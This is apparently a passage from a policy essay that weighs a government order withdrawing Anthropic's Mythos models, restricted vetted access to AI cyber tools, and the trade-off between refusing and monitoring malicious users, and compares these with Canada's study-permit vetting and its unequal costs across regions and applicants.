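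Canada was trying to diversify before the shutdown. According to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, Carney launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy on 4 June that included a national supercomputer and other computing under Canadian control. The shutdown can't have caused that plan, but it gave Carney a good example to use in defending it.

The order also undercut the administration's effort to sell American AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump had created the American AI exports programme, which packages chips, models and software for allied countries and offers participating companies faster export licences and help with credit. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said the government's willingness to abruptly withdraw the best models from all foreign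 use showed that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. An unnamed industry source said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI. RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned that such limits could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals.

The White House replied that it was balancing innovation and national security. Joseph Hoefer, the lobbyist quoted earlier on Chinese models, thought the order might be a one-off but that companies would still need a plan for losing part of their technology without warning. The deadline for joining the programme was 30 June, the day the commerce secretary withdrew the order, so applicants had almost no time to see whether the government would issue another.

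More than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. In a letter quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of the signatories regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for the same work. They said Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, and thought the Chinese government probably had better models than it had made public.

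The letter's two main arguments are in some tension. If other models are nearly as good, attackers lose little from the order, but so do defenders who can switch. Yet the signatories also called it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools, which suggests that the difference between models matters. The arguments can both be true if a defender who has built a working system around one model loses weeks moving to another, while an attacker was already using something else.

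These are predictions and complaints, not counts of customers who left. The signatories' use of open-source models shows that alternatives existed, but that use began before the order. Better evidence would be a lasting rise after 12 June in foreign customers' use of Chinese or European open-weight models, larger than the rise among Americans. That comparison would still be imperfect, because Americans lost access too. Government contracts take months to change, so an eighteen-day interruption might not show up in purchases until well into 2027.

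The order covered only two models, so most refused customers could most easily switch to an older Claude model, which still had its safeguards and Anthropic's monitoring. A provider that refuses someone its best model can often keep them as a customer by offering an older one.

### Refusing a user or watching them

One argument against refusing users is that it sends them to open-weight models, which they can run without safeguards or monitoring. The argument for refusing is that those models are less capable, and that even a lag of a few months lets defenders fix flaws before attackers can find them as easily.

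Which is right depends on how good the substitute is and how well the provider's monitoring works. Suppose a malicious user would do a certain amount of damage with the best model if nobody were watching. If the provider serves them, its monitoring prevents a share *m* of that damage. If it refuses them, there is a probability *s* that they switch to another model, with which they do a share *d* as much damage. Refusing is safer when

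*sd* < 1 − *m*.

An open-weight model six months behind the frontier can handle tasks about a third as long as the frontier model can. If it can also do only a third of the damage, which is a big assumption, and every refused user switches to it, then refusing users is safer than admitting and monitoring them unless monitoring prevents more than two-thirds of the damage. Monitoring probably isn't that effective against a patient intelligence service, and users it catches can also switch. But once the open-weight model catches up, refusal is worse if monitoring prevents any damage.

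So far this assumes the provider knows who is malicious. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, though, the check flagged 9 malicious people and about 200 honest ones. With no substitute model and no monitoring, refusing them all is worth it if each malicious user would do more than about 22 times as much harm as a refusal does to an honest one. Now suppose monitoring would prevent half of the harm from malicious users, and every refused user switches to another model, where the malicious ones can do a third as much harm. Refusal then prevents only a sixth of the original harm, and the threshold rises to about 133. The harm from help with a pathogen would easily exceed that, but the harm from a slightly better phishing email probably wouldn't.

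The head start for defenders is worth more than this calculation allows, because fixing a flaw in June protects everybody from then on. The partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws before most people could use a comparable model. But a head start helps only the defenders who have the model. Under the June order, even the American organisations that got Mythos 5 back first were without it for two weeks, or about 8% of a six-month lead, and foreign defenders waited longer. The argument for a head start supports restricting a model to vetted defenders and giving them access quickly, which is nearly the opposite of what the government did on 12 June.

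### Who bears the cost

A rule that is the same for everyone can be much harder on some applicants than others. A single applicant to Canada must show money for living costs on top of tuition and travel. The required amount was C$10,000 until the end of 2023, rose to C$20,635 in January 2024, and has been C$23,448 since September 2026. IRCC's *COW* (2025), a briefing note, explains that the C$10,000 figure dated from the early 2000s and left students in a precarious position, which is a fair reason to raise it. A rich family will hardly notice the increase, but a poorer one may have to give up the application, even if relatives in Canada would have housed the student for free.

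Unclear instructions make this worse. Hogan's auditors examined 51 applications that IRCC had refused for lack of funds. In 23 of them, officers had expected documents that the instructions didn't mention, such as an explanation for a large deposit. Applicants who can pay a good adviser are more likely to include such documents.

IRCC acknowledges that approval rates are generally lower for applicants from regions such as Africa. In August 2024 it started a pilot programme to make access fairer for French speakers. The programme attracted only 780 applications in its first year, against a forecast of 2,300. According to early figures, officers approved 71% of them, a far higher rate than for other applicants from the same countries. The people who applied may have been unusually strong candidates, but the difference suggests that a better-designed route can admit people whom the ordinary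 one turns away.

Regions can also lose more students than planned. IRCC expected approvals to fall by no more than 10% in four of Canada's smaller provinces and to rise in two others. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that they fell by at least 59% in all six. One reason was that IRCC had set each province's allocation by assuming a 60% approval rate everywhere, although its own records showed that rates varied widely between provinces.

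Vetting for AI models also favours applicants who are already well placed. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve their most capable cyber tools for organisations, so an independent researcher has to find an employer or do without the tools. A security certificate or a compliance officer costs a 10-person firm far more per user than it costs a bank. When the government limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, a small firm abroad had no obvious way to join them.

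Open-weight models give a refused AI user a better fallback than a refused student has. A researcher in Dhaka who can't get Mythos can download a model that is some months behind and start work the same day, whereas a student refused by Canada may lose a year. Running the model on their own machine also keeps the researcher's unpublished work away from any provider, though few people own a machine that can run a frontier-size model. But the researcher would be looking for flaws with an older model than the vetted companies have, and perhaps older than a well-funded attacker has.

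Hogan's auditors could see the harm to small provinces because IRCC records applications and approvals by province. AI companies could publish the same figures for their vetted programmes by country and size of organisation, along with the number of people who abandoned an application. A company that approved 90% of large American firms and 20% of small African ones would have to explain the difference, though it might have good reasons for it.
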